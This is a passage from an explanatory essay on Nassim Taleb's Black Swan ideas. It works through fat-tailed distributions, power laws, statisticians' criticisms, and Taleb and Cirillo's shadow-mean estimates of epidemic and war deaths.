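These results do not show that voters are indifferent to prevention. Voters can see relief arrive, but they usually cannot tell whether a new flood barrier is a wise precaution or a favour to a politically connected builder. The political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty have shown formally that voters with this doubt may favour relief even if they would prefer effective prevention. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarises survey research from 2022, reports that legislators tend to assume, wrongly, that the public cares more about relief. But it is easier to favour preparedness in a survey than to remember it when voting, and election returns are better evidence of what politicians can expect.

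If the legislator's law in Taleb's example had taken effect a month after the attacks, hardly anyone would have objected to its cost. Voters support preventing a disaster they have just seen, which is another reason people prepare for a repeat of the last surprise rather than a different kind of disaster.

### Do Black Swans explain almost everything?

Hindsight bias makes history look more predictable than it was. Taleb makes the much stronger claim that a small number of Black Swans "explain almost everything in our world". In *Terrorism and Bathtubs* (2018), Mueller and Stewart again accuse him of selection bias, saying he picks out the surprises that turned out to matter and ignores the ones that did not.

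Taleb claims that most great changes come from surprises. To test this, one would have to list the great changes, however they came about, and count how many were sudden and unexpected. Surprises that led to little, like the Air India bombing of 1985, would not enter that count. They would be evidence against him only if he had claimed that surprises usually have great consequences. But they matter a great deal to a government that has just been surprised and wants to know how much is likely to follow.

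Mueller and Stewart's other historical objection, that most important change is probably gradual, does challenge the claim directly. The spread of literacy and the fall in child deaths might be examples. Neither side can prove its case for history as a whole, because nobody has a complete list of great changes or an agreed way to weigh them.

Mueller and Stewart also argue that when a surprise has an extreme impact, the cause is mainly people's reaction to it. The assassin at Sarajevo in 1914 killed two people, and governments turned this into a world war. Mueller and Stewart estimate that the indirect costs of 9/11 were at least as large as the direct ones. Taleb could accept all of this, because his definition requires an extreme impact, whatever its cause. The argument still affects what governments should do, because they have some choice in how they respond to a surprise they cannot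 prevent.

Taleb writes in *The Black Swan* that the ten most extreme days in fifty years account for half of the stock market's returns. To see how such a figure can arise, suppose an index grows by 7 percent a year for fifty years, which multiplies an investment by about 29. Suppose also that its ten best days brought gains averaging 6.5 percent and its ten worst brought losses averaging 8 percent. An investor who missed only the ten best, out of more than 12,000 trading days, would end up with about 16 times the original sum. One who missed only the ten worst would have 68 times the original sum, and one who missed all twenty would have 36 times. A handful of days can therefore halve or double the final sum, but the good and bad extremes largely cancel, and the investor gets "half the returns" only by missing the best days and keeping the worst.

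Returns are also concentrated in a few companies, and the extremes do not cancel out. In *Do Stocks Outperform Treasury Bills?* (2018), the economist Hendrik Bessembinder examined about 26,000 US shares from 1926 to 2016. The best-performing 4 percent of companies accounted for the market's entire gain over short-term government debt. This is strong evidence that a few cases can dominate a total, but not that those cases were Black Swans. The oil company Exxon, one of the largest contributors, was already very large in 1926 and grew for most of a century. Showing that the winners were surprises would also require a record of what investors expected of them.

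Deaths are more like the companies than the trading days, because peaceful years don't bring back the people who died in a war, and a few wars account for a large share of all war deaths.

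## Mediocristan and Extremistan

Taleb sorts quantities into two imaginary countries. In Mediocristan, where tails are thin, no one observation can change the total or the average much once the sample is large. In Extremistan, where tails are fat, a few rare observations can dominate both, as when a single war accounts for a large share of a century's war deaths. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* illustrates the difference with height and wealth. If the basketball player Yao Ming joins 99 people of average height, he has about 1.3 percent of the group's combined height. If Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, joins 99 average earners, he has 99.99 percent of the group's wealth.

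Mediocristan and Extremistan classify quantities, not observers. A well-informed person may see a catastrophe coming in Extremistan, and a badly informed one can be surprised in Mediocristan, though the surprise will rarely matter much. Taleb insists in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* that fat tails are not the same as Black Swans and only "make them worse".

### Two tall people and two rich people

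Suppose two people picked at random have a combined height of 4.1 metres. Taleb points out that they are probably about 2.05 metres each, not 10 centimetres and 4 metres.

Two men whose heights add up to 4.1 metres could both be 2.05 metres tall, or one could be of average height and the other a giant. Men's heights roughly follow a normal distribution, the bell curve, with an average of about 1.75 metres and a standard deviation (a measure of typical distance from the average, written sigma) of about 7 centimetres. In a normal distribution, the relative likelihood of a value *z* standard deviations from the average is e^(−z²/2). A man of 2.05 metres is 4.3 standard deviations above average, and a man of 2.35 metres is 8.6. Because the formula squares the distance, two men of 2.05 metres are about 95 million times as likely as one of 1.75 metres and one of 2.35 metres.

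Taleb does the same arithmetic with the chance of exceeding a given size. The chance of a value more than 3 sigma above average is 0.00135, so the chance of two such values in two independent draws is 0.00135 squared, or about 1.8 in a million. The chance of a single value more than 6 sigma above average is about 1 in a billion, so the pair is roughly 1,850 times as likely as the single event. (A strict comparison would pair the 6-sigma event with an ordinary one, but Taleb notes that this would not change the conclusion.) For two 4-sigma events against one 8-sigma event, the ratio is about 1.6 million. In Mediocristan, a disastrous total therefore almost has to come from many bad events.

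If two people picked at random are worth 36 million dollars together, the most likely split, by Taleb's estimate, is about 35,999,000 dollars and 1,000 dollars. For example, if wealth follows a power law with an exponent of 1.5, the chance of exceeding an amount falls by a factor of about 2.8 each time the amount doubles. If one person in 10,000 is worth more than 18 million dollars, then about one in 28,000 is worth more than 36 million. The chance that at least one of the two people is that rich is about 1 in 14,000, while the chance that both are worth more than 18 million is 1 in 100 million. In Extremistan, a very large total is therefore more likely to come from one extreme case than from two moderately large ones.

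Both examples assume that the two people are unconnected. A married couple with 36 million dollars might well have 18 million each.

Actuaries have long known that this difference determines which risks they can insure. Filip Lundberg worked on the theory early in the twentieth century, and Harald Cramér formalised it in the 1930s. An insurer can spread its risk if a very large total loss is more likely to come from many claims than from one. Taleb concludes that nobody should write an uncapped policy where a catastrophe is possible. A cap puts the insurer's losses in Mediocristan, but the policyholder still bears any loss above it.

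### The formal boundary

Taleb places the boundary between the two countries at the *subexponential* distributions. Take two independent draws, X₁ and X₂, of some quantity that cannot be negative. The distribution is subexponential if, as *x* grows without limit,

P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X₁ > x) → 2

For a very large *x*, the chance that at least one of two draws exceeds *x* is about twice the chance that a particular one does. If the sum of the two draws is also about twice as likely to exceed *x* as a single draw, then the sum exceeds *x* practically only when one draw does so alone. With *n* draws, this ratio approaches *n* as *x* grows. The chance that the sum exceeds *x* is then about the same as the chance that the largest draw does, and a very large sum is about as large as its largest draw.

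The name comes from the exponential distribution, in which the chance of exceeding a value shrinks by the same factor for every unit added. If its average is 1, the ratio above is exactly 1 + *x*, which is 21 at *x* = 20. The ratio keeps growing because large sums come mostly from two fairly large draws. For a power law with an exponent of 1.5, the ratio falls to about 2.01 at a thousand times the smallest possible value.

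### Power laws and the tail exponent

Power laws are a smaller class within the subexponential distributions, and Taleb reserves his strongest warnings for them. He writes the chance of exceeding *x* as

P(X > x) = L(x) · x^(−α)

Here α is the tail exponent and L(x) is a factor that barely changes as x grows. In practice, L is nearly constant above some size. Below that size the formula may not fit, so small events may behave quite differently from large ones.

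The next table takes the size that a quantity exceeds one time in 1,000 and gives the chance of exceeding multiples of that size. For the normal distribution, size means distance from the average.

| Size | Power law, α = 1 | Power law, α = 1.5 | Power law, α = 3 | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting size | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 times | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,800 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 3 billion |
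| 4 times | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 64,000 | 1 in 5 × 10³⁴ |
| 8 times | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 512,000 | 1 in 3 × 10¹³⁴ |

In a power law with exponent α, doubling the size divides the chance of exceeding it by 2 to the power α, whether the size goes from 100 to 200 or from 1 million to 2 million. In a normal distribution, each doubling reduces the chance by a far larger factor than the one before. A lower exponent means a fatter tail. When α is 2 or below, the distribution has no finite variance (the square of the standard deviation), on which many standard methods depend, and when α is 1 or below, it has no finite mean either.

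The exponent also measures concentration. Vilfredo Pareto observed that 20 percent of Italians owned 80 percent of the land, which corresponds to an exponent of about 1.16. With that exponent, the same split repeats within the richest 20 percent, so the top 4 percent own 64 percent of the land and the top 1 percent own about 53 percent.

Large events that follow a power law have no typical size. When a normally distributed quantity exceeds 4 standard deviations, it averages about 4.2 standard deviations. In a power law with an exponent α above 1, events beyond any threshold in the tail average α/(α − 1) times that threshold, or three times the threshold if α is 1.5. If the death tolls of some kind of event followed a power law with α of 1.5, events with more than 1,000 deaths would average 3,000, and those with more than a million would average 3 million.

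Comparing published exponents requires checking which one each author means. Some researchers quote the exponent of the density, which describes the chance of a size near *x* rather than above it. This exponent is larger by one.

### Why fat tails bring fewer moderate deviations

Fatter tails make moderate deviations rarer, although people often assume that they make deviations of every size more common. One can see this by letting the standard deviation of a normal distribution vary, which is how Taleb often fattens its tails.

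Suppose that a quantity is calm on 80 percent of days, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and wild on the other 20 percent, with a standard deviation of 2. Its overall standard deviation is still 1, because 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 4 = 1. These are the chances of landing at various distances from the average, compared with those for an ordinary normal distribution:

| Distance from the average | Normal | Calm and wild days mixed |
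|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 standard deviation | 68.3% | 84.0% |
| 1 to 2 | 27.2% | 9.6% |
| 2 to 3 | 4.3% | 3.7% |
| 3 to 5 | 0.27% | 2.4% |
| More than 5 | 0.00006% | 0.25% |

The wild days account for four fifths of the variance, so the other days must vary less to keep the overall variance the same. Deviations between one and two standard deviations are almost three times as rare as in the normal distribution, while the frequency of those beyond five rises from about 1 in 1.7 million to 1 in 400.

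Taleb's *Four Points Beginner Risk Managers Should Learn from Jeff Holman's Mistakes* (2014) describes what happens when the standard deviation of a normal distribution varies a little. Values within 0.66 standard deviations of the average or more than 2.13 away become more likely, while those in between, which Taleb calls the shoulders, become less likely, so fatter tails mean "more quiet times, not less".

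For this reason Taleb objects to the summary that extreme events are more frequent than people think. Reviewers have often read the book that way, including G. L. Musgrave in *Business Economics* (excerpted in MacTutor's *Reviews of Taleb's Black Swan*). Taleb says Black Swans are more consequential, not more frequent. Judging by the table, whether extremes are more frequent depends on the threshold. Compared with the normal distribution, departures of more than one standard deviation are rarer, and departures of more than five are thousands of times more common. This is also why a fat-tailed hazard tends to leave a long quiet record, like the turkey's.

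The same calculation applies if the standard deviation never changes but nobody knows exactly what it is. In *Branching epistemic uncertainty and thickness of tails* (2019), Taleb and the statistician Pasquale Cirillo start from a normal distribution and suppose that the estimate of its standard deviation may be wrong, the estimate of that error may also be wrong, and so on. Each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same percentage. With five layers of 10 percent errors, a value beyond 3 standard deviations becomes 2.7 times as likely as under the original distribution, and one beyond 5 becomes 146 times as likely. (The printed tables swap the labels for 10 percent and 1 percent.) With errors of 1 percent, the increase at 3 standard deviations is under 2 percent.

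Ignorance about a process can therefore fatten the tails of a forecast even if the process itself has thin tails. The size of the effect depends on how many layers of doubt one adds, and Taleb and Cirillo accept that one may stop adding them where a long track record justifies it. Such a record exists for human height but not for a new kind of weapon.

### Which quantities fall on which side

Deaths belong to Mediocristan when each accident can kill only a few people and one accident does not cause another. Suppose a type of accident kills one person at a time and 400 people a year on average. If the deaths are independent, the yearly count has a standard deviation of √400, or 20. Most years will have between 360 and 440 deaths, and the chance of 800 in a year is less than 1 in 10⁶⁰. Real counts, such as deaths from ladder falls, vary more than this because the population, the weather and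 safety rules change, but one person's fall does not cause others.

An airliner crash can kill several hundred people, a number limited by the seats on the plane. Taleb asks readers to imagine a crash that kills everyone who has ever flown in that plane. He argues that ordinary crashes can be managed by making them less frequent, but that with the imagined kind, how many people each crash kills matters more than how often crashes happen.

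Contagion works like the imagined crash, because each case can cause more. A toy model shows how this can produce a power law. Suppose that an outbreak starts with one case and that each week doctors have a 50 percent chance of containing it; otherwise the total doubles. The chance that the outbreak reaches 2 cases is 1/2, the chance of 4 is 1/4, and the chance of 1,024 is 1/1,024. The chance of reaching *n* cases is about 1/*n*, which is a power law with an exponent of 1. If doctors had a 75 percent chance of containing it each week, the exponent would be 2. An outbreak can become enormous without anything unusual happening in any particular week, if it escapes containment many weeks in a row.

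Wars can grow in a similar way when the other side retaliates, when allies join, or when a government that has already lost many soldiers is reluctant to stop. Wealth can grow in proportion to itself, since an investor with ten times the money earns ten times as much at the same rate of return, and no bodily limit stops one person from owning a million times what another does. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* places financial prices in Extremistan too, reporting that none of the 40,000 securities examined appeared to be thin-tailed.

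Deaths have a cap, since no event can kill more people than are alive. The formal definition concerns what happens as *x* grows without limit, so taken literally it would put every count of deaths in Mediocristan. This is more a weakness of the definition than a reason for comfort, because the cap on a pandemic, about eight billion deaths, is so far above the death toll of any recorded pandemic that it does little to limit the risk.

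It is usually easier to judge a quantity by how it arises than by past data. In an interview with Joseph Noel Walker, Taleb said that an explanation based on energy, or on more knowledge of the physical process, can rule out extreme deviations. A person four metres tall is impossible because bones and hearts could not support that height, not because nobody has measured one.

However, data can sometimes settle the matter quickly in one direction. Taleb calls this Wittgenstein's ruler, because someone who measures a table with a ruler of doubtful accuracy may learn more about the ruler than about the table. Suppose an investor is 99.9 percent sure that a share price follows a normal distribution, and thinks the only alternative is a power law. The price then moves by 6 sigma, which has a chance of about 1 in a billion under the normal distribution and, say, 1 in 1,000 under the power law.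 The investor should now be about 99.9 percent sure of the power law. Days without such a move favour the normal distribution only slightly, because they are common under both. On these figures, it would take about 14,000 of them, or more than fifty years of trading, to favour the normal distribution as strongly as that one day favours the power law. The argument assumes the investor has ruled out other explanations, such as a clerical error in the price.

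### The lognormal distribution

A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows a normal distribution. Lognormal quantities arise when many independent factors multiply together, just as normal ones arise when many independent effects add up. They are the hardest case for Taleb's two countries, because they can resemble either one depending on their spread. The spread is the standard deviation of the logarithm. The share of the total that belongs to the largest 1 percent of cases shows how much it matters:

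| Spread of the logarithm | Share of the total held by the largest 1% |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3% |
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 75% |

A lognormal distribution with a spread of 0.1 looks much like the distribution of human height, but with a spread of 3 it is more concentrated than the land ownership Pareto described. All lognormal distributions are subexponential, so they fall on the Extremistan side of the formal boundary, though unlike the fattest-tailed power laws they have a finite mean and variance. Taleb says that the lognormal "cheats and fools us", and warns people not to take it as good news when their data are lognormal rather than power-law distributed.

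The two can also be very hard to tell apart. Suppose a quantity is lognormal and its natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 2. Starting from the size it exceeds one time in 1,000, the next three doublings in size divide the chance of exceeding that size by about 3.4, 3.8 and 4.3. Under a power law with an exponent of about 1.9, every doubling divides the chance by about 3.8. A few dozen large events could easily fit either curve. After ten doublings, though, the power law gives a chance more than fifty times higher. The choice of curve therefore matters most for events larger than any on record, where there are no data to decide it.

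The lognormal case suggests that Mediocristan and Extremistan are better understood as ends of a scale. Taleb's later work comes close to this view. He proposes a measure called kappa, which depends on how slowly the fluctuations in an average shrink as data accumulate. Kappa is 0 for the normal distribution and 1 for a distribution with no mean.

### The statisticians' objections

In the prologue of *The Black Swan*, Taleb calls the bell curve the "Great Intellectual Fraud" and claims that it ignores large deviations and cannot handle them. In 2007 *The American Statistician* published several responses and a reply by Taleb.

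Robert Lund agreed that extremes are often more important than averages, but accused Taleb of "grandiose overstatements". One of his objections concerned Taleb's story about a casino whose largest losses had nothing to do with gambling, including one from the kidnapping of the owner's daughter. Lund accepted the point but asked what the probability model was supposed to describe. A model of roulette can leave out kidnapping without being wrong, but a casino would be making a serious mistake if it used that model for all its risks.

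Aaron Brown, a friend of Taleb's, found little in the book that was new to statisticians, and complained of errors ranging from basic mathematical slips to "ignorance of entire subfields of statistics". He judged Taleb "maybe 20 percent wrong", but on issues central to statistical practice. The journal's editors, Peter Westfall and Joseph Hilbe, recommended the book for its ideas. They also accused Taleb of a fallacy he describes himself, saying he had met a few statisticians who avoid outliers and concluded from this small and biased sample that all of them do.

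Statisticians already had tools for extremes. Extreme value theory describes the largest values in a sample, much as the central limit theorem describes sums, and Emil Gumbel published a textbook on it in 1958. John Tukey showed in 1960 how badly small departures from the bell curve can upset standard methods. Robust statistics, which looks for estimates that such departures and outliers hardly affect, became an active field after a 1964 paper by Peter Huber, according to *The Role of Robust Statistics in Private Data Analysis* (Chance, 2020). The statistician Andrew Gelman wrote in a 2007 review, quoted in Rajesh Jain's blog post *The Black Swan* (2007), that models built from bell curves can themselves produce black swan behaviour if the analyst lets the scale of the curves vary, as in the mixture of calm and wild days above.

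David Aldous, a leading probabilist, thought Taleb was "sensible (going on prescient)" about financial markets but irrelevant or prone to "ridiculous exaggeration" on much else. Gelman was kinder, and in *Dennis Lindley's and Christian Robert's reviews of The Black Swan* (2009) he said he disagreed with Lindley, an eminent Bayesian statistician, because he had enjoyed the book's ideas and stories, while Lindley had assessed its statistical content.

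The critics are right that Taleb did not discover fat tails, and his own technical work relies heavily on extreme value theory. He has a better answer to them on robust methods. For the invented hazard that kills 10 people in nine years out of ten but occasionally 10,000, the median, a standard robust estimate, is 10 deaths a year, and it would stay at 10 after one of the rare disasters that account for most of the deaths. Taleb argues that a measure may not change after an extreme event precisely because it is uninformative. He accepts that one should check whether an outlier is a recording error. Robust methods are useful if it is, but not if the outlier accounts for most of the risk.

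Taleb's published reply was much more moderate than the book. He said that his criticism applied only to a narrow but consequential set of circumstances. He praised the success of statistics with measurement errors, gambling, thermodynamics and quantum mechanics, and said it also works well in most psychological experiments, because an outlier there counts as only one observation. In 2008 he shifted the blame to people who use statistical products without understanding them. Briggs, in *The limits of statistics*, quotes him as saying that professional statisticians can be "remarkably introspective and self-critical". Almost none of this is apparent from the book's prologue, so the charge of caricature is a fair criticism of the book but a less fair one of Taleb's considered position.

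Taleb argues that people say they know about fat tails and then carry on as before. He describes professors and practitioners who tell him the subject is nothing new just after producing an analysis based on variance or some other thin-tailed measure. He says they assume a different distribution but keep the same tests and statements of significance. His evidence is mostly anecdotal and does not show how common the mistake is. Critics can still agree with him on this point. Advisor Perspectives (2024), a publication for financial advisers, calls his view of conventional techniques "without doubt correct" and their overuse apparently unstoppable. But it calls his claim that almost everybody underestimates extreme events highly debatable and almost impossible to test.

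Downey (2023), in *Taming Black Swans*, points out that statisticians can identify long-tailed distributions, estimate their parameters and make better predictions about rare events. But someone who compares one year's deaths from an epidemic with one year's deaths from ladders has usually done none of this and has only taken two averages.

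## Why past averages mislead when tails are fat

An average of past deaths measures risk only if it is close to the true mean. Statisticians rely on the law of large numbers for this. If independent observations come from the same process, and that process has a finite mean, their average approaches the mean as the observations accumulate. The law alone does not determine how many observations are enough. Taleb sees this as a measurable version of the problem of induction. He asks how much data a claim about an average needs, instead of how many white swans would rule out a black one.

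### How slowly averages settle

For a normal variable, the typical error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. The average of 30 observations has an error about 5.5 times smaller than that of a single observation, and halving that error takes 120 observations. For a power law with a tail exponent α between 1 and 2, averaging n observations shrinks the error by a factor of only about n^(1 − 1/α). If α is 1.5, halving the error takes eight times as much data instead of four. If α is 1.14, it takes about 280 times as much.

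In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, Taleb calculates how many observations a fat-tailed variable needs for its average to be as steady as the average of 30 normal ones. He uses the stable distributions, a family that includes the normal distribution and follows the shrinkage rate above exactly. The second column below gives some of his results. The third gives the number of observations needed to reduce the variable's own error by a factor of 5.5, the reduction that 30 observations give for a normal variable.

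| Tail exponent | Observations needed, by Taleb's measure | Observations needed to cut the variable's own error 5.5 times |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 30 | 30 |
| 1.75 | 75 | 53 |
| 1.5 | 567 | 164 |
| 1.25 | 575,000 | 4,900 |
| 1.125 | 6 trillion | 4.4 million |

For the 80/20 pattern of land ownership, to which Taleb gives an exponent of about 1.14, he calculates that at least 100 billion observations are needed. The third column's method gives about a million for the same exponent. The numbers differ because Taleb gives both variables the same scale parameter, which makes a single fat-tailed observation, on average, more than four times as far from the mean as a normal one. The error in the average shrinks so slowly with more data that offsetting this factor of four takes an enormous number of observations.

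Taleb's estimates of how many observations a reliable average requires vary widely. Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, puts the number above a billion, while Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, put it at 100 trillion for a tail exponent of about 1.13. These counts are too sensitive to their assumptions to take literally, but nobody has even a million wars or epidemics to average.

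The problem is much milder at higher exponents. For a one-sided power law with an exponent of 3, Taleb says 543 observations are needed to match 30 from a normal distribution. That number comes from a shortcut formula, but the convergence rates he tabulates in the same paper imply only about 60.

In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) list 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The average toll is 4.9 million. The Black Death, which they put at 137.5 million deaths, accounts for about 39 percent of the total, and without it the average drops to 3.0 million. If a process has a finite mean, the largest observation's share of the total should shrink towards zero as data accumulate, but in this record it does not.

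### The part of the mean above the record

One can calculate how much of a mean usually lies beyond anything yet observed. Suppose the sizes of events follow a pure power law that starts at 1, so that the chance of exceeding *x* is x^(−a), where *a* is the tail exponent and is above 1. Events larger than some size *K* contribute this much to the mean:

∫ x · a x^(−a−1) dx, from K to infinity = [a/(a − 1)] · K^(−(a−1))

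Setting *K* to 1 gives the whole mean, a/(a − 1). The share of the mean that lies above *K* is therefore K^(−(a−1)).

The next step is to find the likely size of the largest event. Among *n* events, the expected number larger than *K* is n · K^(−a). This equals one when *K* is n^(1/a), so the largest of *n* events is typically about that size. Putting this value into the formula for the share gives

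hidden share ≈ n^(−(a−1)/a)

With 100 events, about 27 percent of the mean is hidden if the exponent is 1.4, and about 55 percent if it is 1.15. Someone who knew the exact chance of every size up to the record, and ignored anything larger, would arrive at less than half the true mean in the second case. More data help slowly:

| Quantity | 100 events | 1,000 events | 10,000 events |
|---|---|---|---|
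| Power law, a = 1.15 | 55% | 41% | 30% |
| Power law, a = 1.4 | 27% | 14% | 7% |
| Power law, a = 2 | 10% | 3% | 1% |
| Men's heights (normal) | 1.1% | 0.11% | 0.01% |

The tallest 1 percent of men have barely more than 1 percent of all the height, so ignoring them changes the mean very little.

After 100 independent observations, the next has a 1 in 101 chance of exceeding them all, whether the tail is thin or fat. The type of tail affects how far it exceeds them. Men in the tallest 1 percent are on average 2.4 centimetres above the cutoff for that group, whereas an event that breaks the record in a power law with an exponent of 1.4 is on average 3.5 times as large as the old record.

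People who treat the worst past event as the worst possible one make what Taleb calls the Lucretius fallacy, after the Roman poet who described a person mistaking the tallest mountain he has seen for the tallest there is. Engineers make this mistake when they build a levee to the height of the worst recorded flood, even though that flood was higher than every flood before it. For American share indices, Taleb estimates that relying on observed frequencies understates the payoff from extreme moves by a factor of 5 to 70.

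### Right on average, usually too low

When tails are fat, most samples give an average that is too low, and a few give one that is far too high. Taleb writes that the sample mean "is biased under fat-tailed distributions", but this does not mean biased in the usual statistical sense. If the true mean exists, the sample mean is still correct on average over many repeated samples.

Suppose that many countries face the invented hazard with a true mean of 118 deaths a year, and each keeps records for twenty years. The 82 percent that never record a year with 10,000 deaths get averages of around 18. About 17 percent record one such year and get an average of around 517. The rest record two or more and get averages above 1,000. The average across all the countries matches the true mean of 118, but no single country's average is close to it.

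A record of a fat-tailed hazard can therefore make the risk look too low or too high. When we don't know whether the record includes a giant event, it is more likely to understate the risk than to overstate it. Once we know it includes one, it may be more likely to overstate the risk, which looks more than four times too high in the example. This matters whenever a disaster prompts people to start counting, as can happen when they choose which years of terrorism to include.

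Other distributions besides power laws also have this property. Taleb and colleagues describe a widely spread lognormal distribution in which 85 percent of observations fall below the mean and half fall below 13 percent of the mean. A power law with an exponent of 1 or less has no true mean for the sample average to approach, and the average tends to rise as data accumulate. With an exponent of 0.62, ten times as much data typically gives an average about four times as large.

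### The shadow mean

Taleb's remedy is to estimate the shape of the tail first and calculate the mean from that. For a pure power law that starts at *L*, the mean is L · a/(a − 1), so only the exponent *a* has to be estimated. The usual estimate is the number of events divided by the sum of ln(x/L) over all of them, where *x* is the size of an event. Because of the logarithm, an event a million times the minimum size adds only twice as much to the sum as one a thousand times the minimum. A giant event therefore changes the estimated exponent only a little, though it can dominate a sample mean.

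Estimating the mean from the tail exponent becomes less reliable as the exponent approaches 1, because small errors in the exponent then produce large errors in the mean. With 100 events and a true exponent of 1.4, the estimated exponent typically falls between 1.26 and 1.54, which implies a mean between 2.9 and 4.8 times the minimum. The true mean is 3.5 times the minimum. If the true exponent is 1.15, the implied mean typically ranges from about 5 to about 30 times the minimum, while the true value is 7.7.

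The estimated exponents for wars and epidemics are below 1, so the formula would give an infinite mean, even though deaths cannot exceed the world's population. *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2015) gives a way to use a fitted power law while respecting that limit. Cirillo and Taleb applied this method to the 72 epidemics.

1. They set the cap *H* at 7.7 billion, the world's population in 2020, and converted each death toll *Y* into a new number, Z = L − H · ln[(H − Y)/(H − L)], where *L* is the smallest toll that counts. This barely alters the tolls on record. The Black Death's 137.5 million becomes about 138.7 million. But a toll of 7 billion would become about 18 billion, and a toll equal to the cap would become infinite. *Z* therefore has no upper limit and can follow a true power law.
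2. They chose a threshold of 200,000 deaths, above which the converted tolls look like a power law. About 35 percent of the epidemics are above it.
3. They fitted a curve to those epidemics. Its shape parameter, which is 1 divided by the tail exponent, came out at 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52. The exponent is therefore about 0.62.
4. They converted the fitted curve back into deaths, with the cap restored, and calculated its mean. The result was 20.1 million deaths per epidemic above the threshold. The recorded epidemics above it average 13.9 million.
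5. They combined this with the ordinary average for the smaller epidemics, which gave an overall mean of 7 million deaths per epidemic instead of 4.9 million.

Taleb and Cirillo call the result a shadow mean, because nobody can see it directly in the data.

To test the estimate, they made 10,000 copies of the data in which each death toll varied randomly by up to 20 percent, and another 10,000 in which they deleted between one and seven epidemics. The shape parameter remained above 1. These tests suggest that errors in old chronicles don't undermine the result, but they do less to address the main difficulty, which is that only 25 epidemics are above the threshold.

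The result also depends on which scale goes into the formula. Cirillo and Taleb report a scale of about 1.17 million deaths for epidemics above the threshold. Using that scale in the 2015 formula raises the mean above the threshold from 20.1 million to about 57 million, and the overall mean from 7 million to about 20 million. They seem to have used a smaller scale that applies to all 72 epidemics. With the larger scale, lowering the shape parameter by one standard error gives a mean above the threshold of about 14 million, close to the recorded average, while raising it by one standard error gives almost 150 million.

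Estimates for wars also vary. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) puts the shadow mean at 2.4 times the sample mean for wars with more than 100,000 deaths, after adjusting for population. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* puts the ratio at 3.5. These estimates are fair evidence that the recorded averages are too low, but poor evidence of the size of the gap. The physicist Álvaro Corral has disputed the method.

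### The masquerade problem

Taleb uses the reasoning of Wittgenstein's ruler to argue that one event 20 standard deviations from the average can rule out a thin tail, but no run of quiet years can rule out a fat one. He calls this the masquerade problem and compares fat tails to criminals, who can pretend to be honest more easily than honest people can pretend to be criminals.

Taleb's example is the Argentine stock market, which collapsed on 12 August 2019. Anyone who had estimated the tail exponent from earlier prices would have had to lower the estimate overnight, but no single calm day could have required them to raise it.

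Years without an event still give some evidence of how likely it is. By a common rule of thumb, *n* such years rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a yearly chance above about 3/*n*. A century without an event therefore suggests that the chance is below about 3 percent a year.

A century without a disaster puts a rough upper limit on how often it happens, but not on how many people it would kill. A disaster with a 1 percent chance of happening each year has the same chance of not happening in a century whether it would kill 10,000 people or 10 million. But it adds 100 deaths a year to the mean in the first case and 100,000 in the second.

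Taken alone, the asymmetry implies that no record of bathtub deaths, however long, can exclude a year in which a million people drown in the bath. But we can exclude such a year because we know how people drown, just as we know enough about bones and hearts to exclude a person four metres tall. The masquerade problem is therefore most serious for hazards whose mechanism either allows enormous events or is poorly understood.

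### Doubt about the parameters

Even someone who has the right kind of distribution has to estimate its parameters, and uncertainty about those estimates fattens the tail, as it did when Taleb and Cirillo layered errors on a normal distribution. They illustrate the idea with a person who estimates that an event has a probability of exactly zero. If that estimate could be off by one percentage point, the probability to plan for is above zero. Because a probability cannot be negative, the error can only raise it.

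Uncertainty about a power law's exponent raises both the expected size of events and the chance of extreme ones. Suppose an analyst's best estimate of the exponent is 1.4, but the true value is equally likely to be 1.2 or 1.6. For a power law that starts at 1, those two exponents imply means of 6 and about 2.7, which average 4.3. If the analyst were sure of 1.4, the mean would be 3.5. The uncertainty also doubles the chance of an event at least a thousand times the minimum size, and makes an event at least a million times the minimum size about eight times as likely. These chances rise because the lower exponent adds more to the far tail than the higher one removes.

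Growth rates have a similar effect on epidemics. An outbreak that grows by 15 percent a day for thirty days ends up about 66 times as large as it began. If the rate is equally likely to be 10 or 20 percent, the average outcome is about 127 times the starting size, almost twice as much. Taleb and colleagues give a more general result. If the growth accumulated over an outbreak follows an exponential distribution, the number of deaths follows a power law. The toy outbreak that doubled each week until doctors contained it is a special case of this result.

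When the error is the same percentage in every layer of doubt, the variance grows without limit as the number of layers increases. Taleb and Cirillo also examine errors that shrink from layer to layer. If the first error is 20 percent and each later one is nine tenths of the one before, the variance ends up only 23 percent higher than with no doubt, but the tails are still noticeably fatter than the normal distribution's.

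Doubt does not always raise an estimate of risk. The calculation with the exponents holds their average at 1.4 and assumes that the quantity follows a power law. An analyst who thought the tail might be thin would calculate a lower mean than one who was certain of a power law with an exponent of 1.4.

### What the extrapolation assumes

The shadow mean is reliable only if the fitted tail continues beyond the data. For epidemics, almost nine tenths of the shadow mean comes from epidemics deadlier than the Black Death, the worst on record. If such epidemics are rarer than the curve implies, for example because people flee or isolate themselves, the estimate is too high. The 72 recorded epidemics contain no evidence either way. The curve has some theoretical support from the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, which implies that, for a wide class of distributions, events above a high enough threshold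 approximately follow a curve of the kind Taleb and Cirillo fit. But the theorem does not show that a threshold of 200,000 deaths is high enough, and raising it leaves fewer epidemics to check the fit against.

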